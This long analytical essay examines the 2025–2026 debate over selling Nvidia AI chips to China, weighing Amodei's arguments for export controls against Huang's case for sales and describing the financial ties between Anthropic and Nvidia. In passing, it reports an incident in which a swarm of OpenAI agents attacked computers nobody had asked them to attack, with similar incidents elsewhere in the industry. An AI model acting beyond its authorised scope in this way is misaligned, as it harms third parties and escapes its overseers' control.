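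Chip controls would not remove the other obstacles, which are American. Amodei may be right that he and Hassabis could work things out, but "me and Demis" left out OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's company, any of which could carry on alone. Leicht points out that the risk would be almost as great if even one major developer refused to join, and that some people think the president could use antitrust law against companies that coordinate. Trump had shown no interest in the idea by mid-September, though Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

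### What stayed the same and what changed

Amodei's opposition to the sales has hardly changed. In January 2025 he wanted to ban even the H20, which BIS allowed at the time. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again called for strict controls on AI hardware. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei's view of the danger has also been stable. In the July statement he ranked authoritarian governments with superior AI as his first concern, ahead of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't do what their makers intend.

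Amodei's view of the purpose of America's AI lead has changed a great deal. In the DeepSeek essay he preferred a "unipolar" world, in which only the US and its allies have powerful AI, to a "bipolar" one, in which China has it too. He thought America might be able to make a temporary lead permanent, because AI systems would help to build smarter ones. By September 2026 that same process was the first of his two reasons for slowing down, because he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

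Amodei did not always think a slowdown was worthwhile. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he wrote, the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He still rejects a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build it.

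He has also asked for wider controls over time. In the DeepSeek essay, which was about chips, he was fairly relaxed about smuggling. He argued that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and a million chips may be physically difficult to move. Eighteen months later he was calling the smuggling "rampant". In June he proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, and he backed two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. By November he had added a third, on chip security, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His calls for measures against smuggling, rented chips and distillation are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of his argument, that refusing to sell chips is enough.

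The January 2025 essay treats China purely as a rival, but the later ones also consider cooperating with it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei thought limited cooperation might be possible on preventing AI-designed biological weapons, since China has an interest in that too. By July he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and accepted that the tests would have to be global and would need the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. In November he described his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

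### Does a lead in models become military dominance?

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei goes from a Chinese lead in AI to Chinese military domination without explaining how one would produce the other. Different countries could lead in test scores, cyberattack, robotics and the use of AI in factories, and a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, whereas a benchmark lead might disappear with the next release.

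He also argues that Amodei reduces national power to the quality of models. A model can't produce a drone without minerals, energy, factories and trained military units, and a country's strength in these things doesn't change when a laboratory releases a new model.

Amodei's June essay partly answers this objection. If 10 million of the imagined geniuses worked on drone manufacture, AI would supply much of the engineering that Bauschard says a model lacks. But they would still need the factories, and Amodei said at Davos that AI can't speed up everything, giving chip manufacture as an example.

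Amodei gives a better answer in the DeepSeek essay, where he argued that even equal AI could favour China, which could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. So the more weight Bauschard gives to factories, the more reason America has to stop China from matching its models. But if China's factories count for so much, a small American lead in AI may not make up for them, so Amodei's case needs the lead to be large.

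The US lead in AI wasn't large in 2026. The comparison with swordsmen and Marines assumes a gap of three years, whereas Hassabis put China only months behind. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports one institute's finding that Anthropic's top model led its Chinese counterpart by 2.7 percent. A gap that small could still grow and become decisive if the leader's models improved their successors faster than the follower's did. Much of the military argument therefore depends on this loop, which Amodei and Hassabis discussed at Davos. Chips would then matter even more, since a country needs compute to run thousands of automated researchers as well as to train them.

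Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. But the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. His claim in that passage that American companies are "carefully preventing" loss of control is weaker, because in the same essay he describes OpenAI's swarm and says that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

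Amodei introduced that passage by agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bessent later defended the rules on older Nvidia chips. The two can agree about the danger but disagree about what to do, because Amodei's conclusion also depends on how much an H200 would help China.

### Could the policy provoke the race he fears?

An overwhelming American lead, which Washington may see as a safety margin, might frighten Beijing into acting before it was too late. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American effort. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls partly to the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, a belief Washington has to expect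 Beijing to share.

Amodei answered in June that the coalition would begin with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, and that ideally the whole world would join. He had also written in 2025 that the aim was to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and economic benefits of AI. But the coalition's members would have to reject AI-powered repression and deny chips to adversaries. China's leaders may well read that as a demand to change how they govern before they can buy the chips.

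The Chinese government was hostile to Amodei's September essay. The foreign ministry called his warning "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and Stan writes that the commerce ministry responded with an accusation of Cold War thinking. Some American critics agreed. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Shultz accused him of agitating for an "AI Cold War" while denying it.

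Hostile statements are weak evidence that withholding chips would lead to conflict, and Beijing's conduct over the H200 suggests it would not. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, which they would hardly have done if they saw going without American chips as an intolerable threat. The FP Analytics scenario begins with American companies approaching AGI, which they could do whether or not Nvidia sold older chips to China. The scenario is therefore a stronger argument against seeking an overwhelming lead than against refusing to sell the H200.

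But it does raise a difficulty for the slowdown. Amodei wants America to widen its lead and then use it to work on safety. Chinese leaders would see the lead widen but could not easily check that American companies were holding back, and they might assume that the strongest models were being kept secret. His embedded evaluators could help if their findings convinced people in Beijing as well as in Washington. Leicht and Singer stress the importance of such verification tools, but say that the science behind them is new and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

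### Withholding chips while asking for cooperation

The Chinese commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Amodei's position was contradictory because he admits that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation but proposes to hold China back. The two governments did cooperate somewhat in 2026, while the US was still refusing to sell China its best chips. At the Beijing summit in May, they discussed AI guardrails and a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent attributed Beijing's interest to America's lead, which is close to Amodei's own view of what a lead can do.

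But those talks didn't test the policy Amodei wants, because the administration was licensing H200s at the time. Lawder also reported that the US had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy them. The summit is compatible with the view that the sales helped the mood, and also with the view that the chips still withheld gave Beijing a reason to talk.

In September, within days of China rejecting Amodei's proposal, Xi made a state visit to Washington, during which the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in November. Singer thinks Beijing probably refused to slow down because of the politics of the moment, and may change its mind as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

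The United States and China could set up a hotline despite a dispute over chips, because each wants to know about a runaway system or an AI-assisted plague in the other's territory, and neither has to give anything up to find out. A joint slowdown would require much more of China, which would have to agree to stay behind while America kept both its lead and the chips. A promise to relax export controls is one of the few things Washington could offer in return, but Amodei insists on keeping the controls, which would rule out that offer.

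Critics disagree about which half of his policy to drop. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to the slowdown. Amodei would slow down by no more than America's lead, a limit meant to avoid helping China, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than any lead America now has over China, so an agreement with Beijing is probably unavoidable. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible to show it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

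## Huang's case for selling American chips to China

Jensen Huang also wants Americans to talk to China about the dangers of AI, but he would keep selling it chips in the meantime. He gave his fullest defence of the sales in April 2026, in a long and often heated exchange with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Jensen Huang*, Patel said he wasn't sure what he thought about the sales and liked to argue against his guests. He had earlier asked Amodei why America and China couldn't each have a country of geniuses, but he argued against the sales when he interviewed Huang.

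Patel based his questions on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced a few days before but was not releasing to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be exceptionally secure. Patel asked whether America would be in danger if Chinese companies had enough chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it. Huang replied that they already had enough chips.

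### What China already has

Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" and that China had plenty of it. He added that China makes 60 percent or more of the world's mainstream chips, has half of the world's AI researchers and has abundant electricity. Huawei had just had its best year ever and had shipped "millions" of chips. A month later he said that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was exporting its technology to the rest of the world, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* (2026).

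The figure for mainstream chips is weak evidence, because these are mostly older kinds used in cars and appliances. Patel said the better measure was the total number of calculations China's chips can perform. He cited estimates that China had about a tenth of America's capacity, and blamed manufacturing for the gap. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. Export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the machines that print the finest patterns, so their best factories were still at 7 nanometres while Nvidia was moving to 3 and below.

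Huang answered that China could use more chips, which is how Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 works. Linking more chips uses more electricity, but Huang said that China had empty "ghost" data centres with the power already connected. American companies are short of power, so they need chips that do as much as possible with each watt. He argued that old chips are good enough where power is nearly free. Patel objected that Huawei's memory was also much slower. Huang said that linking more chips would solve that too, since Huawei is a networking company and knows how to make many chips act as one.

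Patel estimated that Huawei's 910C chip had between a third and a half of the H200's performance. At that rate, a Chinese company would need 200,000 to 300,000 of them to match 100,000 H200s, before counting the performance lost in linking them. Cheap electricity makes the extra chips affordable to run, but Huawei would still have to make them. When Patel asked how many Huawei had shipped, Huang said "a ton" and then "millions", which doesn't show whether Huawei could make enough.

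Huang's point about empty data centres also weakens his case. If China has buildings and power waiting, it is short of chips and could use an imported H200 immediately. Several critics said so after the interview, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, agreed. Mowshowitz also noticed that Huang claimed America had 100 times more compute than anywhere else while arguing that China had enough. The larger the American lead, the more each exported chip increases China's compute in proportion.

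Huang's argument about a threshold is more persuasive. In his view, the dangerous abilities Patel described require a certain amount of compute, and China had "already reached that threshold and beyond". Better methods also keep lowering that amount. He said Blackwell's transistors were only about 75 percent better than those in Hopper, which came out three years earlier, yet Blackwell was 50 times more energy-efficient. If so, improvements outside the transistors contributed a factor of nearly 29 (50 ÷ 1.75). China's many researchers could find such improvements too, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to look for them.

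The 50-fold figure overstates Blackwell's advantage, because it reflects how efficiently whole systems run certain models. By the measure in the export rules, a B200 has only about 2.3 times the processing power of an H200. But Huang is right that clever design can make up for much of the disadvantage of inferior manufacturing.

Patel argued that there was no threshold and that any extra compute is useful. He found this more worrying because China has many talented researchers, who would be more productive with more compute. He also pointed out that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand. A threshold makes some sense for training, since a company either has enough compute to produce a particular model or doesn't, but it makes much less sense for running the model, since twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many copies.

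### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

The rest of Huang's case is about software. To use an AI chip well, a programmer has to break a calculation into thousands of small pieces and control how data moves between them. CUDA, Nvidia's software for this, includes libraries of ready-made routines for common jobs, such as multiplying large tables of numbers or passing data between chips. Many AI developers use these routines through a framework, such as PyTorch, without ever writing CUDA code themselves.

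Huang described several advantages that reinforce one another. Developers write for CUDA first because they want their software to run on as many machines as possible, and he said several hundred million Nvidia GPUs were in use, with some in every major cloud. Customers then buy Nvidia's chips because the software they want already runs on them, which gives developers more reason to write for CUDA.

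Long use has also made the platform reliable. When a program fails, its author can usually assume the mistake is in the new code, not in the "mountain of code" underneath. Nvidia's engineers work directly with AI companies, and Huang said they often double the speed of a customer's model.

A developer who switches to another company's chips gives up these advantages. Some programs will run with few changes, but the small, tuned routines known as kernels may need rewriting, and the model may run slowly until someone rewrites them. Huang compared CUDA to x86 and Arm, the chip designs that most computer and phone software is written for. Both are hard to displace because replacing an ecosystem takes so much time and effort.

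Patel doubted that this still tied the largest customers to Nvidia. About 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from five cloud companies, which have the resources to write their own kernels. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang replied that this took a lot of work and called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He was more concerned about users in the Middle East and the global south, who would want a model that worked well as soon as they installed it.

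CUDA's hold is therefore probably strongest on small developers and weakest on companies with large engineering teams, such as Alibaba and Tencent, two of the approved buyers of the H200. AI may also make CUDA easier to leave. Huang told Patel that Nvidia uses "a ton of AI" to write its own kernels, and a company that wants to leave CUDA can use AI for this too. Mowshowitz expects AI to do much of the work of moving models between chips.

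Huang thinks China matters especially because half the world's AI developers work there and they publish many open models, which anyone can download and run. He said these models were built on Nvidia's technology. If Chinese developers designed them for Huawei's chips, buyers in India, Africa or Southeast Asia would have a reason to choose Huawei too. "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first," he said, would be "horrible" for America.

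Patel asked why an open model would stop running on other chips. Huang replied that if its makers had optimised it for Huawei's design, Nvidia's would be at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz answered that Nvidia's chips are so much better that they could lose some efficiency and still come out ahead. If an H200 is twice as fast as a Huawei chip, the tuning would have to more than double the Huawei chip's relative speed to make it faster. Huawei could still win on price or availability, and both would improve if it made chips in much larger numbers.

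### The 5G comparison and the Chinese market

Huang fears that export controls will let Huawei reach that scale. In prepared remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to develop its products and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He had similarly told Patel that the policies Patel was defending had driven America's telecoms industry out of most of the world.

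Huawei became the largest supplier of equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. Its main Western competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, are Swedish and Finnish. Huang's comparison rests on how Huawei grew large in China, sold cheaply abroad and became difficult to remove once countries had built their networks around its products. AI chips might be even harder to replace, because phone networks follow common international standards while CUDA belongs to Nvidia alone.

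But the history gives less support to his remedy. America's big equipment makers were in decline long before Washington restricted exports to Huawei in 2019. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. Both declined even though they had sold equipment in China while Huawei was growing there. 5G shows how a company with a huge home market can come to dominate exports, but it doesn't show that American sales in that market would stop it.

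Amodei had conceded at Davos that such an argument might make sense for telecoms, but he and Huang disagree about whether AI chips belong in the same category. Huang called Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons "lunacy".

Huang also said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry". That month he warned of a "tremendous loss", according to Fortune's *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'* (2025). Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, reports that by October he was saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, and that what harms China can often harm America as well.

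Patel put Nvidia's revenue at about $60 billion a quarter. If the $50 billion is a yearly figure, as seems likely, winning the whole Chinese market would have added about a fifth to Nvidia's sales, but Nvidia was prospering without that revenue. Huang's stronger point is that the same sales would matter more to Huawei, which needs customers to pay for its development.

Patel suggested that Nvidia might eventually lose the Chinese market whatever Washington did, which plainly annoyed Huang. "That losing proposition, that losing mindset, makes no sense to me," he said. He thought Nvidia should have the chance to compete: "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?" A month later he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, and blamed the export controls, as eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. In his view, the controls had done the damage he had warned of.

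### Talking to China

Huang told Patel that China was an adversary and that he wanted the United States to win. But he thought "victimizing" the Chinese and "turning them into an enemy" was probably not the best way to make the world safe. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and both countries to agree on what not to use AI for, and he repeated this when Patel raised cyberattacks. He also expected defenders to have thousands of AI agents watching each powerful one, and said they would need open models to build such systems.

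Mowshowitz supports talks but considers them a hopeless substitute for export controls. He says China already carries out cyberattacks it has agreed not to, so a new promise would need verification, and Huang proposed none. Chinese companies also publish their models, so even if Beijing kept its word, North Korea could download one and use it for an attack. Mowshowitz thinks it would be easier to agree not to build a dangerous capability than to let everyone have it and forbid certain uses.

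Amodei would keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China. Selling the chips first, as Huang would, might improve relations but would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

### What Huang accepts

Huang doesn't argue for unlimited sales, and he told Patel that "nobody's advocating all or nothing." He agreed that the United States should be ahead and have the most compute, and said it should have Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips in abundance. When Patel described a Chinese company using Nvidia's chips to find the flaws in American software first, Huang said, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." But the only means of preventing it he offered were America's existing advantages in chips and researchers.

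He made similar concessions in public throughout the year. In June he told shareholders that Nvidia would put national security ahead of sales (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). In December he told the House committees that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). Two days later he gave senators three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and open models should remain available (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

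The second principle gives Americans priority, but China could still buy Nvidia's best chips later, as long as it bought fewer. The January rule is stricter because it keeps Blackwell out of case-by-case review no matter how many of the chips Americans already have.

Priority would also be hard to honour during a shortage. Huang told Patel that Nvidia didn't have enough GPUs to meet demand and generally served customers in the order they ordered. Mowshowitz infers that a chip sold to China is one an American customer can't have. The certifications in the January rule are meant to prevent that.

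His Senate statement was also more cautious than his House remarks. It didn't mention Huawei or 5G, and much of it dealt with smuggling, which he had discussed with far more certainty in earlier years. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, read the House remarks as an effort to secure a future for open models and keep CUDA relevant.

### The next few years and the next few decades

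Patel's other historical examples were Tesla and Apple. Tesla sold excellent electric cars in China for years, and Apple sold excellent phones, but neither made China dependent. Chinese companies built their own, and both industries now flourish. Huang replied, "We are not a car," arguing that drivers can change brands easily but software developers can't. This answers the Tesla example well but the Apple example less well, because the iPhone also has many developers writing software for it, and Chinese manufacturers still built successful rivals.

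Patel also accused Huang of holding two incompatible positions, that Nvidia's chips are good enough to beat Huawei's and that China can do just as well without them. If the first is true, selling the chips must give China something it lacks, and if the second is true, it's hard to see why they would keep anyone loyal. Huang said that people without a better choice take the only one they have, and that Nvidia's chips were better mainly because they were easier to program. Pressed further, he said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

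The two positions are compatible if Huang means that China has enough compute to be dangerous but would still prefer Nvidia's chips. He would then have to show that the additional compute does little harm, but he mostly described the harm of losing the market instead.

Patel and Huang were also thinking about different periods. Patel was worried about the next few years, when AI models may become able to carry out devastating cyberattacks. Because Anthropic had reached Mythos-level capabilities first, it could give American companies about a month to repair their software before releasing the model. On this view, even a short lead is valuable, and a Chinese company with more chips might have eliminated it. Huang asked, "What is the critical year you're talking about?" He said that if the next few years were critical, it was even more important for the world to build its models on American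 technology.

Huang predicted that within a few years America would want to export its technology to India, Africa and Southeast Asia and would regret having given up China. The loss he described would last much longer, as developers trained on Huawei's system and governments bought compatible hardware. He and Amodei could both be right, since selling H200s could help Chinese hackers in 2027 and refusing to sell them could leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor in 2040. Which danger matters more depends largely on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance of power between countries.

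Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, said he could predict people's reactions to the interview from whether they expected the leading companies to achieve AGI soon. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees that this matters a great deal but thinks Huang is wrong even if AI is an ordinary technology. Huang describes the AI industry as a cake with five layers, from energy at the bottom to applications at the top, and says America must win them all. Mowshowitz points out that an Nvidia chip in China would use Chinese electricity to run Chinese models and applications, so only the chip layer would be American.

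In the longer term, Mowshowitz expects Beijing to stop Nvidia's sales if they ever threaten Huawei's growth. Nvidia could then sell in China only while its chips were useful there and posed no danger to Huawei, which is nearly the opposite of what Huang promises. Mowshowitz's criticism is sometimes abusive, and he assumes that Huang cares about little except selling chips. But he owns Nvidia shares, so he isn't arguing from financial interest.

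The technology writer Ben Thompson defends selling older chips with a better argument than Huang's. It is open to the same objection about Beijing, but it doesn't depend on claiming that China has all the chips it wants, so it avoids most of the contradictions that Patel found.

A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's article suggested another reason for the sales, which Huang could hardly give in public. An invasion of Taiwan would probably shut down the factories that make Nvidia's chips, so China would have more to lose from a war if it depended on those chips. This deterrent might be very valuable if it worked, but China would have to rely on a supply that Washington could also cut off, which Beijing has been trying to avoid.

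Dean Ball, a policy writer who favours rapid AI development, regretted that Huang had, in his view, mostly failed to make his case. Ball said it was almost impossible for a young AI policy researcher to be taken seriously without supporting export controls. If he is right, good arguments for the sales may be scarce partly because few people in the field have an incentive to look for them. Mowshowitz says he would welcome such arguments but hasn't heard any.

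## Anthropic and Nvidia as partners, and what each stands to gain

Amodei and Huang were business partners throughout this argument. On 18 November 2025, nine weeks before Davos, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Chief executives rarely attack a new investor's sales in public, but Amodei compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with arming North Korea.

### The November 2025 deal

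Microsoft, the third party to the deal, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In return, Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which would run Claude on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic could also contract for up to a gigawatt more. The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Engineers from Anthropic and Nvidia would adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's future chips to Claude. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner.

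Nvidia could expect to get its money back through sales. Huang had told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Microsoft would buy the machines, and Anthropic would pay for them through its cloud bills.

The two companies had done little business before. Anthropic's founders used Nvidia's chips in their early research but then took billions of dollars from Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic冲刺万亿估值IPO，英伟达拟投百亿美元与芯片巨头深度绑定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report. Huang told Patel in April 2026 that Google and Amazon had invested heavily and that Anthropic had used their chips in return. He said Nvidia couldn't make such an investment at the time, and he called it "my miss" that he had failed to see that no venture capitalist would put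 $5 billion to $10 billion into an AI laboratory.

By late 2025 Anthropic needed more compute than its existing partners could supply. Its sales had passed $1 billion in the quarter to September, mainly because software developers were buying its tools. It turned to Nvidia and Microsoft, until then important allies of its competitor OpenAI. Amodei, Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella announced a deal by video. Amodei praised Nvidia's part in the AI boom and said the partnership was only beginning, 凤凰网 reports.

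How much Nvidia has paid is less clear. Anthropic said in February 2026 that a $30 billion fundraising round included part of the money Nvidia and Microsoft had promised, but did not say how much. In September, Nvidia was in talks to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026). In November, Nvidia agreed to pay $10 billion for about 120 million shares at $83 each, or 0.91 percent of the company.

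Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports those figures in its newsletter *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, and links the purchase to the 2025 pledge but says the link is its own. If Nvidia had already paid part of that pledge in February, the purchase and the pledge can't be the same investment, and Nvidia's total investment would be between $10 billion and $20 billion. The shares Nvidia bought in November carry no votes, so they give it no say in what Anthropic tells Congress about export controls.

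### How far Anthropic depends on Nvidia

Anthropic's early staff wrote software that lets Claude run well on several kinds of chip. Most AI companies had to court Huang for chips, but Anthropic could also get them from Google and Amazon. Its prospectus lists this "multi-chip" strategy as a major competitive advantage.

InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* and Forkast describe Anthropic's main supply agreements. With the Microsoft deal, they include:

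| Supplier | Chips | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium | up to 5 gigawatts |
| Google and Broadcom | Google's TPUs | about 3.5 gigawatts, from 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | up to 1 gigawatt at first |
| SpaceX (Colossus 1, Memphis) | Nvidia, more than 220,000 GPUs | 0.3 gigawatts |
| Volta Infra (Norway) | Nvidia | 0.13 gigawatts |

Nvidia's chips account for about 1.4 of these 9.9 gigawatts, or a seventh. This share is approximate because several figures are maximums and the table leaves out AMD's chips and a second SpaceX site. Nvidia's share was probably larger in 2026, since the Google chips in the table don't start arriving until 2027.

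Nvidia matters more financially. Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The SpaceX contract could cost $45 billion by May 2029, though either side can leave on 90 days' notice, and the Norwegian contract costs $10 billion. The three deals total about $102 billion, about as much as the Amazon agreement. Anthropic also owes Broadcom about $125 billion in rent over five years.

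Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit*, describes Anthropic as less dependent on Nvidia than some of its rivals and reports that it has been exploring its own chips. That description seems right. If Nvidia had cut Anthropic off after Davos, Anthropic would have lost capacity it badly needed but could still have trained and run Claude.

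Nvidia also had reasons to keep Anthropic happy. Huang told Patel that Anthropic accounted for "100%" of the growth in both TPUs and Trainium. He was exaggerating, since Google trains its own models on TPUs, but he was right that Anthropic is the most important outside customer for Nvidia's two strongest competitors. Punishing Anthropic would have sent it back to those competitors.

Nvidia is not the only Anthropic supplier that also invests in the company. After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, many times Nvidia's holding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent. Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders make chips that compete with Nvidia's,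 which is relevant when weighing Anthropic's arguments for restricting Nvidia's sales.

### Whom Amodei criticised

At Davos, Amodei spoke mostly about the government. When asked about David Sacks, the official who had argued most openly for the sales, he declined to name anyone. In his published remarks, he doesn't accuse Nvidia of breaking a rule or ask it to turn down Chinese orders. He granted that the argument for selling might make sense for telecoms.

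Boeing plainly stands for Nvidia in Amodei's comparison, and he was mocking Nvidia's profit from the sales. Nvidia had also lobbied for permission to sell, so attacking the policy meant attacking something the company wanted. He criticised Nvidia's argument and its business in China, but not its honesty.

Nvidia had been ruder to Anthropic the previous May. The AI Diffusion Rule, left by the Biden administration, was due to take effect within weeks. It sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips those in the middle tier could buy. Anthropic published a post supporting strong controls and asked the government to reduce the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a licence, consider smuggling risks when assigning tiers, and spend more on enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*.

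PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* reports that, in the post, Anthropic also described smuggling into China as well organised and said known cases involved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave the examples of chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and chips "packed alongside live lobsters".

An Nvidia spokesperson replied to Anthropic on 1 May 2025 that American firms should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. The spokesperson also said that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) called the reply a public rebuke.

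Customs officers had caught people hiding computer parts under a maternity dress and with lobsters, but the parts were ordinary processors and graphics cards. Nvidia was right that nobody could carry a rack of AI servers under a maternity dress. But the examples it mocked were a small part of Anthropic's claim, and smugglers could have moved the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in other ways. Trump's administration dropped the Diffusion Rule later that month, so Anthropic lost that argument in Washington, however good its evidence was.

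Six months later the two companies signed their deal, each knowing what the other thought about China. Nvidia can't have learned anything new about Amodei's opinions from his remark at Davos, but it was surprising that he expressed them so strongly after taking the company's money.

### After Davos

The remark did no visible damage to the partnership. In its next quarterly results, Nvidia listed the investment in Anthropic among its recent highlights. Huang dismissed the nuclear comparison as "lunacy" when Patel put it to him in April, but earlier in the same conversation he had said he was "delighted to be an investor" and that "Anthropic's existence is great for the world."

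Huang did get irritated when the discussion turned to which companies the export controls helped. He asked Patel why he wanted "one layer of the AI industry to lose an entire market" so that another could benefit, and why he was so fixated on AI models and "that one company". Patel had just been describing Anthropic's Mythos, and Huang seems to have taken his argument for controls as an argument on Anthropic's behalf.

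The ties grew closer that autumn, though the two men still disagreed. In September Amodei again asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. That month Nvidia was also in talks about the IPO. When Anthropic began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November, the prospectus already included Nvidia's $10 billion. Huang resigned two days later, so he was still running Nvidia when it agreed to buy the shares.

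Some investors nevertheless thought Huang's departure might help Anthropic, and Garfinkle mentions a venture capitalist who saw a clear upside in it. Olson (2026) reports in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* that when Nvidia brought Huang back, Anthropic's newly listed shares fell while other technology shares rose. Olson suggests that investors may have been choosing between companies that build AI infrastructure and those that sell AI software. One day's trading can't show whether they had China in mind.

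She also expected Huang to be quieter about selling to China after his return, though she thought Trump's "lassitude" might embolden him in private. Huang's Senate testimony on 3 December was cautious. By then Nvidia owned part of Anthropic, and Amodei was still asking Congress to restrict Nvidia's exports.

### What Anthropic gains

Anthropic has weaker competitors if Chinese companies can't get good chips. It doesn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese developers compete with it elsewhere, often with open-weight models. Olson says Amodei has to show that Claude is enough better than these cheaper models to justify a much higher price. His July 2026 objections to the most capable open-weight models, which he made on safety grounds, also support that case.

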